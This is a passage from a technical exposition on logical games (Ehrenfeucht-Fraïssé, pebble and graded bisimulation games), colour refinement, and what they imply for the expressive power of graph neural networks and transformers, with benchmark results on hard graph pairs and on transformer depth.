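In the bisimulation game, only the current pair of states matters. Here every earlier pick stays on the board, and Duplicator has to keep all of them consistent. For structures with finitely many relations, Abramsky and Reggio sketch the proof that Duplicator can win the $n$-round game exactly when $A$ and $B$ satisfy the same first-order sentences of quantifier rank at most $n$. (A sentence is a formula in which a quantifier governs every variable.)

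The textbook chapter *Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé Games* has a small example with the strings 1101 and 1011. We can read them as logs of four tool calls, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Spoiler picks the second 1 in 1101, which has a 1 before it and a 0 after it. No 1 in the other log has both: the first has nothing before it, and the last two have no 0 after them. Whichever 1 Duplicator picks, Spoiler wins in the next round by picking the missing neighbour. The corresponding sentence has rank 2:

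$$\exists x \big( 1(x) \wedge \exists y\,(1(y) \wedge y < x) \wedge \exists y\,(0(y) \wedge x < y) \big).$$

Nested quantifiers reach much further than nested step operators. Let $D_0(x, y)$ mean that $x$ and $y$ are equal or that an edge joins them, and let

$$D_{n+1}(x, y) = \exists z \big( D_n(x, z) \wedge D_n(z, y) \big).$$

The formula $D_n$ means that a path of at most $2^n$ edges joins $x$ and $y$. Each new quantifier picks a midpoint, which doubles the path length the formula can cover. The same chapter proves that no formula of rank below $n$ can express $D_n$. Ten nested quantifiers therefore cover 1,024 edges, while a modal formula of depth 10 covers ten steps.

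### The k-pebble game

The $k$-pebble game limits how many elements the players can keep track of at once. Each structure has $k$ pebbles, numbered 1 to $k$. In each round, Spoiler places a pebble on any element of one structure, and Duplicator places the pebble with the same number on an element of the other. Players can move a pebble already on the board, but its old position no longer counts. Duplicator loses as soon as the pebbled elements fail to match.

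Cai, Fürer and Immerman (1992), in *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification*, prove that Duplicator can survive $m$ rounds with $k$ pebbles on two graphs exactly when the graphs satisfy the same sentences with at most $k$ variables and quantifier rank at most $m$. If the number of rounds is unlimited, only the number of variables matters. Abramsky and Reggio add that this version holds only for finite structures, or for a logic with infinitely long "and"s and "or"s.

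In the proof, pebble $i$ marks the current value of the variable $x_i$. Suppose $\exists x_i\, \psi$ is true in $A$ and false in $B$. Spoiler places pebble $i$ on an element of $A$ that makes $\psi$ true. No reply makes $\psi$ true in $B$, so Spoiler can continue in the same way with the shorter formula $\psi$. The other half of the proof uses characteristic formulas, as in the proof for modal logic.

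It takes $k$ variables to say that a graph contains $k$ nodes with an edge between every two of them. The textbook chapter shows this by comparing a graph of $k$ such nodes with a graph of $k - 1$. With only $k - 1$ pebbles, Duplicator can always answer a move to a free node with a free node in the other graph, and the answer preserves the edges because every two nodes are joined in both graphs.

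Plain first-order logic is also bad at counting. With $n$ pebbles, Duplicator can again survive forever when one graph has $n$ nodes, the other has $n + 1$, and neither has edges. So no fixed number of variables is enough to express that a graph has an even number of nodes.

### Why three variables can describe a path of any length

A formula can use the same variable in several nested quantifiers, each of which overwrites its old value. Abramsky and Reggio use this to express that a path of exactly $\ell$ steps leads from $x_1$ to $x_2$, where the path may visit a node more than once:

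$$\psi_1(x_1, x_2) = R(x_1, x_2),$$

$$\psi_\ell(x_1, x_2) = \exists x_3 \big( R(x_1, x_3) \wedge \exists x_1 ( x_1 = x_3 \wedge \psi_{\ell - 1}(x_1, x_2) ) \big).$$

Here $R(x, y)$ means that a step leads from $x$ to $y$. The variable $x_2$ stays on the destination, while $x_3$ marks the next node on the path. The formula no longer needs the old position of $x_1$, so $x_1$ can move to that next node, which frees $x_3$ to mark the one after it. A longer path needs more quantifiers, but three variables are still enough.

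Reusing variables reduces the number needed but can raise the quantifier rank. "There is a path of three steps" takes four variables and rank 4 without reuse, but three variables and rank 6 with the formula above. Because variables can be reused, a limit on variables also behaves differently from a limit on depth or rank. With finitely many relations, there are only finitely many inequivalent formulas of a given rank, but infinitely many inequivalent sentences use three variables, such as those for paths of length 1, 2, 3 and so on.

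Raßmann, Schindling and Schweitzer (2024), in *Finite Variable Counting Logics with Restricted Requantification*, determined how much expressive power counting logics gain from reusing variables. In their version of the game, the pebbles for single-use variables have to stay where the players first put them. As long as at least one reusable variable is left, no number of single-use variables makes up for the loss of another reusable one. The last reusable variable can be replaced, because a logic with one reusable variable and $k$ single-use variables is strictly less expressive than one with $2k + 1$ single-use variables. Spoiler may also have to save the single-use pebbles for a very long time before reaching a position where they help.

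### Modal logic as a two-pebble game

When modal formulas are translated into first-order logic, each step operator becomes a quantifier. Two variables are enough, because a modal formula never refers back to a state it has left. For example, $\langle \text{open} \rangle \langle \text{save} \rangle \top$ at a state $x$ becomes

$$\exists y \big( \text{open}(x, y) \wedge \exists x\, \text{save}(y, x) \big).$$

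The inner $\exists x$ overwrites the starting state with the state after saving. A third step would overwrite $y$, and so on.

The bisimulation game is a two-pebble game with tighter rules. In each system, one pebble marks the current state. Spoiler must place the other pebble on a state reachable from it in one step, and the first pebble is then free for the next round. Duplicator's task is easier because she only has to match the step's label and the new state's atomic properties.

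The ordinary pebble game can distinguish some bisimilar systems. Suppose one agent has a single state with a "wait" step back to itself, and another has two states with a "wait" step from each to the other. The agents are bisimilar, but $\exists x\, \text{wait}(x, x)$ is true of the first and false of the second, so Spoiler wins the ordinary game in one round with one pebble. Similarly, a first-order sentence meaning "some state allows deletion" can be true because of a state that the agent can never reach. Neither difference can affect how the agents behave, so modal logic is the more natural choice for a tester who can only interact with a system.

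### Counting next states

Suppose $s$ has one next state, $t$ has two, and all three are identical end states. Then $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar, as agents P and M are, but "there are at least two next states" is true at $t$ and false at $s$.

Graded modal logic, which Kit Fine introduced in 1972, can express this. Its step operators have the form $\langle a \rangle^{\geq k} \varphi$, which means "at least $k$ different $a$-steps lead to states where $\varphi$ holds". The ordinary $\langle a \rangle \varphi$ is the case $k = 1$. Each operator adds 1 to the modal depth, however large $k$ is. The formula $\langle \text{open} \rangle^{\geq 2} \top$ separates agent M, with its two mirrored servers, from agent P.

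The game needs a richer kind of round. In the version given in *Graded modal logic and counting bisimulation*, a round from the current pair of states goes as follows:

1. Spoiler chooses a label $a$ and a finite, non-empty set of states that $a$-steps reach from one of the current states.
2. Duplicator chooses a set of the same size among the states that $a$-steps reach from the other current state.
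3. Spoiler picks one state from Duplicator's set, and Duplicator picks one from Spoiler's set. These two become the new current pair.

Duplicator loses if no set of the right size exists or if the new states differ in an atomic property. From $s$ and $t$, Spoiler chooses both next states of $t$ and wins immediately because $s$ has only one.

If every state has finitely many next states, and there are finitely many labels and atomic properties, then Duplicator can survive $n$ rounds exactly when the two states satisfy the same graded formulas of depth at most $n$. The corresponding theorem for ordinary modal logic does not require finitely many next states. The graded version does because a graded formula can specify exactly 50 next states but not infinitely many.

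The same paper gives a counterexample with only two levels. One system has next states $u_1, u_2, \dots$, where $u_i$ has exactly $i$ next states of its own. The other system is the same except for one extra next state, which has infinitely many next states. Spoiler wins in two rounds by moving to the extra state and then choosing a set too large for Duplicator to match, but no graded formula separates the two systems. The game and the formulas agree again if Spoiler can only choose sets of up to $c$ states and formulas can only use numbers up to $c$. A formula's counting rank, the largest number it uses, is therefore a separate limit on what it can tell apart.

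Another way to add counting is to compare quantities. *Interleaving Logic and Counting* (van Benthem and Icard, 2025) studies a modal logic with formulas such as "at least as many next states satisfy $\varphi$ as satisfy $\psi$". This logic cannot separate $s$ from $t$, because doubling all the next states leaves every comparison unchanged. Graded modal logic can separate them, but it has no single formula for "at least as many" that works for every number of next states, so neither logic can express everything the other can.

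### Colour refinement

Colour refinement is a fast procedure for comparing graphs. Each node starts with its label as its colour, or all nodes start with the same colour if the graph has no labels. In each round, every node receives a new colour that records its old colour and how many neighbours it has of each colour. The procedure stops when a round splits no group of same-coloured nodes. It distinguishes two graphs if some colour occurs a different number of times in each.

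On an unlabelled path of five nodes, the first round separates the two end nodes, which have one neighbour, from the three inner nodes, which have two. The second round separates the middle node from the other two inner nodes, because both its neighbours are inner nodes, while each of the others has an end node as a neighbour. Further rounds leave these three groups unchanged.

Each round of recolouring corresponds to one round of the graded game. After $n$ rounds, two nodes have the same colour exactly when they satisfy the same graded modal formulas of depth at most $n$. Recolouring is partition refinement, except that it counts how many neighbours of each colour a node has instead of only checking which colours occur.

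Comparing whole graphs takes a slightly stronger logic, first-order logic with two variables and counting quantifiers. The quantifier $\exists^{\geq k} x$ means "there are at least $k$ nodes $x$ such that", and $\exists^{=k} x$ is short for "at least $k$ but not at least $k + 1$". Cai and colleagues give the example

$$\exists^{=17} x\; \exists^{=5} y\; E(x, y),$$

Unlike a graded modal formula, the sentence "exactly 17 nodes have exactly five neighbours" describes the whole graph, including parts that no path connects.

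Around 1990, Immerman and Lander studied this family of logics, for any fixed number of variables, in *Describing Graphs*. In the corresponding game, Spoiler picks up a pair of pebbles and chooses a set of nodes in one graph, and Duplicator answers with a set of the same size in the other. Spoiler then places one pebble on a node in Duplicator's set, and Duplicator places the other on a node in Spoiler's set. *Computational complexity of the Weisfeiler-Leman dimension* (2024) uses a simpler form, in which Duplicator pairs off all the nodes of one graph with those of the other, and Spoiler chooses one of these pairs for the pebbles.

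Cai and colleagues proved that colour refinement fails to distinguish two graphs exactly when the graphs satisfy the same sentences of two-variable counting logic, and exactly when Duplicator can survive forever in the two-pebble counting game. *Pebble Games and Linear Equations* (2012) gives the same equivalence for the version of colour refinement described here. Cai and colleagues also count the nodes of each colour that are not neighbours, but this makes no difference when comparing whole graphs. Higher-dimensional versions, called Weisfeiler-Leman tests, colour groups of $k$ nodes instead of single nodes and distinguish the same graphs as counting logic with $k + 1$ variables.

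*Graph Learning via Logic-Based Weisfeiler-Leman Variants and Tabularization* defines variants of colour refinement for quantifiers other than "at least $k$" over a node's neighbours, each with a matching bisimulation game.

### Two triangles and a six-node ring

Colour refinement cannot even get started on graphs in which every node has the same label and the same number of neighbours. The standard example compares two separate triangles with a ring of six nodes:

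```
two triangles:                  ring:

   1           4                  1 --- 2
  / \         / \                /       \
 2---3       5---6              6         3
                                 \       /
                                  5 --- 4
```

Both graphs have six nodes and six edges, and every node has two neighbours. All the nodes start with the same colour and still share one colour after each round. In the graded game, Spoiler can choose one or two neighbours of the current node, and Duplicator always has the same number to choose from. No graded modal formula of any depth is true at a node of one graph and false at a node of the other.

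A formula of depth $L$ depends only on the tree of walks of up to $L$ steps from the starting node, which *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* calls the $L$-unravelling. From any node in either graph there are two walks of one step, four of two steps and eight of three steps. Two of the eight three-step walks return to the starting node in a triangle, but none do in the ring. The tree doesn't show this difference because it adds a new node for the end of every walk, even one that returns to its start.

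First-order logic can express that a walk has come home if it has enough variables. With three pebbles, Spoiler wins in three rounds by placing them on the three nodes of a triangle. Duplicator would need three nodes of the ring with an edge between every two, and there are none. The corresponding sentence is

$$\exists x\, \exists y\, \exists z \big( E(x, y) \wedge E(y, z) \wedge E(z, x) \big).$$

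It has three variables and rank 3, reuses no variable, and has no counting quantifiers. Colour refinement does not distinguish the two graphs, so by the theorem above they satisfy the same two-variable sentences, even with counting.

Cai and colleagues use a version in which each triangle has one red, one yellow and one blue node, and the same three colours repeat around the ring. The colours do not help Spoiler with two pebbles either, because every red node in both graphs has one yellow and one blue neighbour. The triangles are the carbon skeletons of two cyclopropane molecules and the ring is that of cyclohexane, so the limit matters for graph neural networks that classify molecules.

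### No fixed number of variables is enough

Two variables with counting are enough for most graphs. Cai and colleagues cite a result by Babai, Erdős and Selkow that colour refinement fails to give a standard form to at most a fraction $n^{-1/7}$ of all graphs with $n$ nodes. Cai and colleagues also settled the open question of whether four variables with counting are enough for every graph.

No fixed number of pebbles is enough to tell all graphs apart. Cai and colleagues start from a graph $T$ that is hard to cut into small pieces. They replace each node with a small cluster of nodes and each edge with two parallel links between clusters. A "twist" on an edge crosses its two links. Swapping nodes within a cluster moves a twist from one edge to the next, so two twists can be brought together and cancel out. A single twist can be moved but not removed, so the graph with one twist is different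 from the graph with none, although the two look the same locally.

Duplicator always keeps the twist in the largest pebble-free region of $T$. To expose the twist, Spoiler must cut that region up, which takes more pebbles than Spoiler has if $T$ is well enough connected. For suitable choices of $T$, the number of variables needed to tell the two versions apart grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

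### Formula size

The size of a formula is the total number of occurrences of atomic formulas, negations and quantifiers in it. A formula can have low rank and few variables and still be very long. For example, each extra quantifier in $D_n$ adds only 1 to the rank but makes two copies of the previous formula, so the size roughly doubles.

Games for formula size start with a budget $w$ and two sets of structures, because one formula must have the same truth value in every structure in a set. Spoiler wins by reaching a position where a single atomic formula is true throughout one set and false throughout the other. A negation or quantifier reduces the budget by 1. To play an "or", Spoiler splits one of the sets in two and divides the remaining budget between the parts, and Duplicator chooses which part to continue with. Spoiler has a winning strategy exactly when some formula of size at most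 $w$ separates the two sets.

Fournier and Turán (2025), in *A Game for Counting Logic Formula Size*, added counting quantifiers to this game and applied it to linear orders, which are lists where a formula can test which of two elements comes first. They proved that a formula with three variables and no number above $t$ in its counting quantifiers must have size at least $\sqrt{n}/t$ to distinguish an order of size $n$ from a longer one. As far as they know, this is the first such bound for counting logic. For $t = 1$, which is ordinary first-order logic, it doubles the earlier bound of $\sqrt{n}/2$ by Martin Grohe and Nicole Schweikardt. The simple formula they give has size proportional to $n/t$, so the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$.

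Rank grows much more slowly than size. Fournier and Turán also show that formulas of rank $k$ with counting up to $t$ cannot distinguish any two orders of length at least $(t+1)^k$. A formula without counting needs a rank of at least 20 to separate an order of a million elements from a longer one, but with three variables it needs a size of at least 1,000.

### Game comonads

Abramsky and Reggio describe the limits on modal depth, quantifier rank and number of variables in a common framework from category theory, the study of structures through the maps between them. For each game and each limit $k$, a game comonad turns a structure $A$ into a new structure $\mathbb{G}_k A$, whose elements are the sequences of moves possible in $A$ within that limit. For the $k$-round bisimulation game, $\mathbb{G}_k A$ is the tree of walks of up to $k$ steps used earlier to explain why the triangles and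 the ring look alike. The comonad includes a map that sends each sequence to the element where it ends, and a rule for extending maps from single moves to whole sequences. In a one-sided game, where Spoiler always plays in $A$ and Duplicator only has to preserve the relations that hold there, Duplicator's winning strategies correspond exactly to the relation-preserving maps from $\mathbb{G}_k A$ to $B$. The framework also connects each limit to a measure of a structure's shape. For example, the number of variables corresponds to tree-width, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. If $A$ is finite, then $\mathbb{G}_k A$ is finite for a fixed modal depth or quantifier rank, but infinite for a fixed number of pebbles, because the players can keep moving the same pebbles forever.

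## Comparing the expressive power of neural network architectures

If Duplicator can survive $L$ rounds of the graded game from two nodes, no graph neural network with $L$ layers can tell those nodes apart. This holds for every setting of the weights, so the limit comes from the architecture. Researchers have matched other architectures, including the transformers that underlie today's language models, to other logics in the same way.

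### Message passing

Most graph neural networks work by message passing. Each node $v$ starts with a vector of numbers $\lambda^0(v)$ that encodes its label. In each layer, the network merges the vectors of the node's neighbours with an aggregation function, such as a sum or a maximum, and combines the result with the node's own vector:

$$\lambda^{l}(v) = \text{comb}\Big(\lambda^{l-1}(v),\ \text{agg}\,\{\!\{\lambda^{l-1}(u) : u \text{ a neighbour of } v\}\!\}\Big).$$

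The double braces stand for a multiset, which records how often each vector occurs but not which neighbour it came from. After the last layer, a classification function turns each node's vector into a label, such as true or false. Training adjusts the weights inside these functions.

The proof of the bound shows, by induction on $l$, that if two nodes $v$ and $v'$ are $l$-round equivalent in the graded game, they have the same vector after $l$ layers. For $l = 0$, this holds because the two nodes have the same label. Luo and Virtema (2026) give the proof in a more general form in *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks*.

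Suppose the claim holds for $l$ and that $v$ and $v'$ are $(l+1)$-round equivalent. The nodes divide into classes of $l$-round equivalent nodes. If $v$ has $k$ neighbours in some class, Spoiler can choose exactly those $k$. Duplicator must answer with $k$ neighbours of $v'$ from the same class, because if the answer included a node outside it, Spoiler would pick that node and win in the remaining $l$ rounds. So $v'$ has at least as many neighbours in each class as $v$ does, and by symmetry the numbers are equal. By the induction hypothesis, nodes in the same class have the same vector after $l$ layers, so the aggregation function receives the same multiset at $v$ and at $v'$. The combination function then receives the same two inputs at both nodes, and their vectors after layer $l+1$ are equal.

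This argument holds whatever the two functions are. A network can give the same vector to nodes that colour refinement separates, but it can never separate nodes that share a colour. So no message-passing network, however deep, can distinguish the two triangles from the six-node ring.

### Which properties a network can compute

In the other direction, a network can compute any graded modal formula. It reserves one entry of each node's vector for each part of the formula and sets the entry to 1 where that part is true and to 0 where it is false. Let $\sigma$ be the function that cuts a number off below 0 and above 1. Then "not" is $\sigma(1 - x)$, "and" is $\sigma(x + y - 1)$, and "at least $k$ neighbours satisfy $\varphi$" is

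$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{u} x_\varphi(u) - k + 1\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the neighbours $u$. One layer for each level of nesting is enough.

Barceló and colleagues turned these two observations into an exact result in 2020, and most later work starts from it. A message-passing network can compute a node property definable in first-order logic on all graphs if and only if a formula of graded modal logic defines that property. The result assumes that the same network is used for graphs of every size, that it computes with real numbers of unlimited precision, and that it cannot gather information from the whole graph at once.

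The restriction to first-order properties is necessary. A network can check whether a node has more red neighbours than blue ones by subtracting one sum from the other, but no first-order formula can express this for every number of neighbours. Later papers have removed the restriction either by adding arithmetic to the logic or by weakening the network. In a bounded network, the aggregation function replaces every count above some number $c$ with $c$, so the network can no longer compare arbitrary sums.

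Barceló and colleagues also studied networks with a global readout, which adds a summary of all nodes to each layer. These networks can compute everything that two-variable counting logic can express on undirected graphs. Luo and Virtema report that Hauke and Wałęga settled an open question in 2026 by showing that these networks can also compute at least one first-order property that this logic cannot express.

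*Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* avoids the restriction in another way. It considers networks whose acceptance of a node survives certain changes to the graph, and needs no assumption about first-order logic or about the functions inside the network. The graphs are finite and undirected, with yes-or-no labels. There are three cases:

- If acceptance survives the addition of new nodes with their edges, some graded formula that uses "not" only directly in front of atomic properties is equivalent to the network.
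- If it also survives new edges between old nodes and new labels on them, a graded formula without "not" is enough.
- If it also survives the merging of nodes, the formula needs no counting either.

"At least two neighbours are nitrogen atoms" belongs to the second case. Extra atoms and bonds cannot make it false, but merging the two nitrogen atoms can. The proof shows that in any infinite list of trees of bounded height, some tree fits inside a later one. The output of a network with $L$ layers depends only on the tree of walks of up to $L$ steps, so finitely many smallest trees determine everything the network accepts. Each of these trees has its own formula, and joining the formulas with "or" gives a single formula for what the network accepts.

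### Templates and node identifiers

Networks can be made to distinguish more graphs than colour refinement does in several ways. Luo and Virtema let a network aggregate over small patterns called templates. A template has a root and may specify which edges must be present and which must be absent. At each node, the network collects the vectors from every way of fitting the template into the graph with the template's root at that node. Ordinary message passing is the special case where the template is a single edge.

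A network with a triangle as its template separates the two triangles from the ring in one layer. The template fits at each node of a triangle in two ways, one for each order of the other two nodes, and fits nowhere in the ring. For any finite set of templates, Luo and Virtema define a matching game relation, a version of colour refinement and a modal logic with an operator for each template. Bounded networks define exactly the same properties as the logic, and the game limits what even unbounded networks can separate. However, the designer has to choose the templates in advance, and a triangle template does not help a network separate pairs that differ only in some other pattern.

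Unique node identifiers look like a more general remedy, since a network could use them to detect that a walk has returned to its starting node. The network's output should not depend on which identifiers the nodes have, so *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues, 2026) examines what a network can compute when its output must be the same for every choice of identifiers. With sum aggregation and arbitrary combination functions, such networks can compute exactly the properties that depend only on the part of the graph within a fixed distance of the node.

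Identifiers add no expressive power if the combination functions are continuous, a positive output means acceptance, a negative output means rejection and the network never outputs exactly zero. For example, suppose the nodes of a triangle are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and those of the ring are numbered in order 1, 2, 3, $1+\varepsilon$, $2+\varepsilon$, $3+\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the numbers of each ring node and its neighbours approach those of a triangle node and its neighbours, so the network's output on the ring approaches its output on the triangle. Since the output on the triangle is not zero, the two outputs have the same sign once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The verdict cannot depend on the numbering, so the network accepts both graphs or rejects both under every numbering.

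This matters in practice because the usual building blocks of neural networks are continuous. If zero is allowed and counts as a rejection, the argument only rules out accepting the triangle while rejecting the ring. Soeteman and colleagues show that identifiers do add expressive power in that case.

### Graph transformers

A transformer uses attention, which lets each element gather information from all the others and give more weight to some. In a graph transformer, the elements are nodes. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues, 2026) studies pure graph transformers, which ignore the edges, and GPS-networks, which combine attention with message passing in each layer. The versions it studies lack positional encodings, the extra numbers that many practical systems use to describe a node's place in the graph.

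The usual form of attention gives a node $v$ the weighted average

$$\frac{\sum_u e^{s(v,u)}\, x_u}{\sum_u e^{s(v,u)}},$$

where $u$ runs over all nodes of the graph, $x_u$ is the information that $u$ provides, and $s(v,u)$ is a score that the network computes from the vectors of $v$ and $u$. If a graph contains twice as many nodes of every kind, both sums double and the average stays the same.

Ahvonen and colleagues use this to define a new equivalence. Two nodes have the same graded type if Duplicator can survive forever in the graded game starting from them. Two nodes $v$ in $G$ and $w$ in $H$ are global-ratio graded bisimilar if they have the same graded type and, for a single positive ratio $q$, $G$ contains exactly $q$ times as many nodes of each graded type as $H$ does. No GPS-network with real numbers can separate such nodes.

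The simplest pair that this relation does not separate is a graph with one node labelled $p$ and a graph with two nodes labelled $p$ and no edges, where the ratio is $q = \tfrac12$. If one of the two nodes is unlabelled instead, no such ratio exists, because the first graph has no unlabelled node, and a GPS-network can separate the graphs. The relation also does not separate the two triangles from the ring, where $q = 1$, because all twelve nodes have the same graded type. Attention to the whole graph does not help separate them unless the network also has positional encodings or something similar.

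For first-order properties, GPS-networks with real numbers are equivalent to graded modal logic plus an operator for "somewhere in the graph there is a node such that". They can therefore express that some node has label $p$, but not that at least two nodes do. They can also compare proportions, which goes beyond first-order logic. For example, a single attention layer that weights all nodes equally computes the share of nodes labelled $p$, so it can check whether at least half have that label. For first-order properties, pure graph transformers are equivalent to the same logic without the operators for neighbours.

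Real computers round their numbers, which removes some of a network's expressive power and adds some. With floating-point numbers, repeated addition eventually stops having any effect. In one tiny format that Ahvonen and colleagues use as an illustration, adding 0.25 repeatedly gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and then 1 forever, since the format has no 1.25. A network with a fixed format therefore cannot compare proportions in graphs of every size. But a weight rounds to zero when too many nodes share it, so the network can detect that there are many nodes and can count them in absolute terms. GPS-networks with floating-point numbers have exactly the same expressive power as graded modal logic with "at least $k$ nodes in the whole graph", and this equivalence is not restricted to first-order properties. These networks can separate the graph with one labelled node from the graph with two.

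### Benchmarks of hard graph pairs

The theorems describe the best network of a given design. Whether training finds such a network has to be tested, and researchers have built test sets from graphs that colour refinement cannot separate. Wang and Zhang (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness*, found that the early sets contain few distinct graphs. EXP has 1,200 graphs but only three substantially different pairs, CSL's 150 graphs are copies of just ten, and SR25 has 15 graphs. Most networks score either perfectly or no better than chance on these sets.

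The BREC benchmark has 400 pairs of graphs with 10 to 198 nodes. Colour refinement cannot distinguish the two graphs in any pair. Basic pairs contain small, irregular graphs, while regular pairs contain graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours. Extension pairs come from a comparison of four ways to strengthen graph neural networks, and CFI pairs come from the twisting construction of Cai, Fürer and Immerman. Even the counting game with four pebbles cannot distinguish the graphs in the hardest pairs.

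Wang and Zhang train a separate network on each pair of graphs to push the outputs for the two graphs apart. They then shuffle the node numbering many times and use a statistical test to check whether the outputs differ by more than rounding errors. They also compare one graph with shuffled copies of itself, which a reliable method should not tell apart. The benchmark thus measures whether a network can separate a given pair, but not whether it generalises to new graphs.

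The table shows how many pairs some of the methods separate. The first row is an exact procedure, the Weisfeiler-Leman test that matches the counting game with three pebbles, and the other rows are trained networks.

| Method | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-pebble test | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| PPGN, designed to match that test | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 |
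| I²-GNN, which is good at counting cycles | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 |
| Graphormer, a graph transformer | 16 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 79 |

PPGN matches the three-pebble test everywhere except on the CFI pairs, where it separates 23 instead of 60. These graphs are large, and information has to travel far to expose the twist. PPGN falls short because training did not produce weights that separate all 60 pairs, although such weights exist. I²-GNN separated 70.2% of all pairs, the most of the 16 neural networks in the study.

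Some newer designs work with groups of nodes. *FloydNet* (2026) describes a network that keeps a vector for each pair of nodes. If it starts from only the labels and edges, it can separate no more than the three-pebble test does, but versions for larger groups have higher limits. *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler--Leman* (2026) reports an exact procedure that separates 359 pairs, including 139 of the 140 regular ones, and 40 of the 41 pairs it misses are CFI pairs. It also separates all 105 pairs of the 15 SR25 graphs, which the three-pebble test cannot tell apart. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that even a single message-passing layer, with suitable positional encodings, can separate most of the BREC pairs that colour refinement cannot.

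Ordinary graph datasets contain few pairs of non-isomorphic graphs that colour refinement cannot tell apart. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, ran colour refinement on 11 popular datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks. In eight of them, one round was enough to distinguish every graph from all non-isomorphic graphs in the dataset. In NCI1 and NCI109, it identified 94% and 95% of the graphs after one round and all of them after three. In MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, it identified 32% after one round, 93% after two and 96% after three. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (2023) also found that three rounds separate all or almost all non-isomorphic instances in most of the benchmarks it examined.

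The data support a narrower claim than Zopf's conclusion that limited expressive power does not hold networks back in practice. A network that can tell all the molecules in a dataset apart can in principle fit their labels, but it may have to rely on features that merely correlate with the right answer. It still cannot compute "this atom is part of a triangle" in general, and it may fail on new molecules where that correlation breaks down. This is again the difference between separating inputs and computing a property. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, finds that the limit matters for some tasks and not for others. Expressive power is the bottleneck for molecular properties that depend on counting rings, while many node-classification tasks are limited by the data or by the tendency of deep networks to make all node vectors alike.

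### Transformers and formulas about strings

A language model reads a string of symbols instead of a graph. In each transformer layer, every position gathers information by attention, in most language models only from earlier positions. The natural logics for comparison are temporal logics, whose formulas are true or false at a position in a string.

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, use a temporal logic that can count. The term $\#[\varphi]$ stands for the number of positions up to the current one where $\varphi$ is true. Formulas can add such numbers, compare them, and use "not" and "and". For example, a string of brackets is properly matched if

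$$\#[\text{open}] = \#[\text{close}] \;\wedge\; \#\big[\,\#[\text{open}] < \#[\text{close}]\,\big] = 0,$$

which means that there are as many closing as opening brackets and that at no point have more brackets closed than opened. The depth of a formula is the largest number of $\#$ operators nested inside one another, which is 2 here. This logic is equivalent to C-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers compute.

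Yang and colleagues prove that a formula of depth $k$ can define a set of strings exactly when a transformer with $k$ layers can recognise it. Their proof covers transformers that have no positional encodings and round numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except in the sums inside attention.

They then prove that each additional level of depth lets formulas define more sets of strings. Let $L_k$ be the set of strings that consist of $k$ alternating blocks of $a$'s and $b$'s, starting with $a$. For example, $aabbba$ is in $L_3$. A formula of depth $k+1$ can define $L_{k+1}$, but no formula of depth $k$ can.

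The proof starts from the fact that a formula of depth 1 depends only on the last symbol and the total number of each symbol. We can draw a string as a path that goes one step right for each $a$ and one step up for each $b$. A comparison such as $2\,\#[a] \le 3\,\#[b]$ is true on one side of a straight line and false on the other. A formula contains finitely many such comparisons, so we can find an arbitrarily large rectangle that avoids all their lines. Inside it, each comparison is always true or always false. If we fix the path before and after the rectangle, we can replace the innermost comparisons with constants and obtain a formula that is one level shallower. Repeating this leaves a formula of depth 1. It would still have to tell whether the free part of the string has its $b$'s before its $a$'s or the other way round, but it cannot, because both orders have the same totals.

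To test the prediction, Yang and colleagues trained transformers with one to ten layers on $L_3$ to $L_{12}$. The task was to state, after each symbol, which symbols could come next. This is slightly easier than recognising the whole set, because every string in the data is valid. Under the theory, $k$ layers are enough to do this task for $L_{k+2}$ but not for $L_{k+3}$. For each set, the models trained on 800 strings of 201 to 250 symbols, and the test strings had up to 400 symbols. An answer counted as correct only if it was right at every position.

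| Strings | Layers needed in theory | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with that many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_4$ | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| $L_5$ | 3 | 51% | 100% |
| $L_6$ | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| $L_7$ | 5 | 49% | 100% |
| $L_8$ | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| $L_9$ | 7 | 66% | 95% |
| $L_{10}$ | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| $L_{11}$ | 9 | 31% | 96% |
| $L_{12}$ | 10 | 27% | 62% |

Accuracy jumps at the depth given by the theory, but the theorem doesn't predict how accurate a trained model will be. A model with one layer too few still gets many strings right, since the theorem only rules out getting all strings of all lengths right. The ten-layer model reaches only 62% on $L_{12}$, although some setting of its weights would solve the task.

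### Precision, attention and written reasoning

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) instead assumes that transformers round every number, including the sums inside attention. If attention spreads evenly over too many positions, each weight rounds to zero. These transformers therefore cannot count without limit, and the logic that matches their expressive power has a single temporal operator, "at some earlier position $\varphi$ was true".

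Even this operator takes some care, because the weights vanish if $\varphi$ was true too often. Li and Cotterell's construction therefore uses two layers. The first searches for an earlier position where $\varphi$ is true, which works if there are not too many. It also marks each position where $\varphi$ is true and this search succeeded. The number of marks is limited, so the second layer can find them reliably. At every position, at least one of the two searches gives the right answer.

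The same logic can define exactly those sets of strings that a finite deterministic automaton can recognise without ever returning to a state it has left. An automaton is a machine that can change state with each symbol it reads. The logic cannot express whether a symbol has occurred an even number of times, because the automaton would have to switch back and forth between "even" and "odd".

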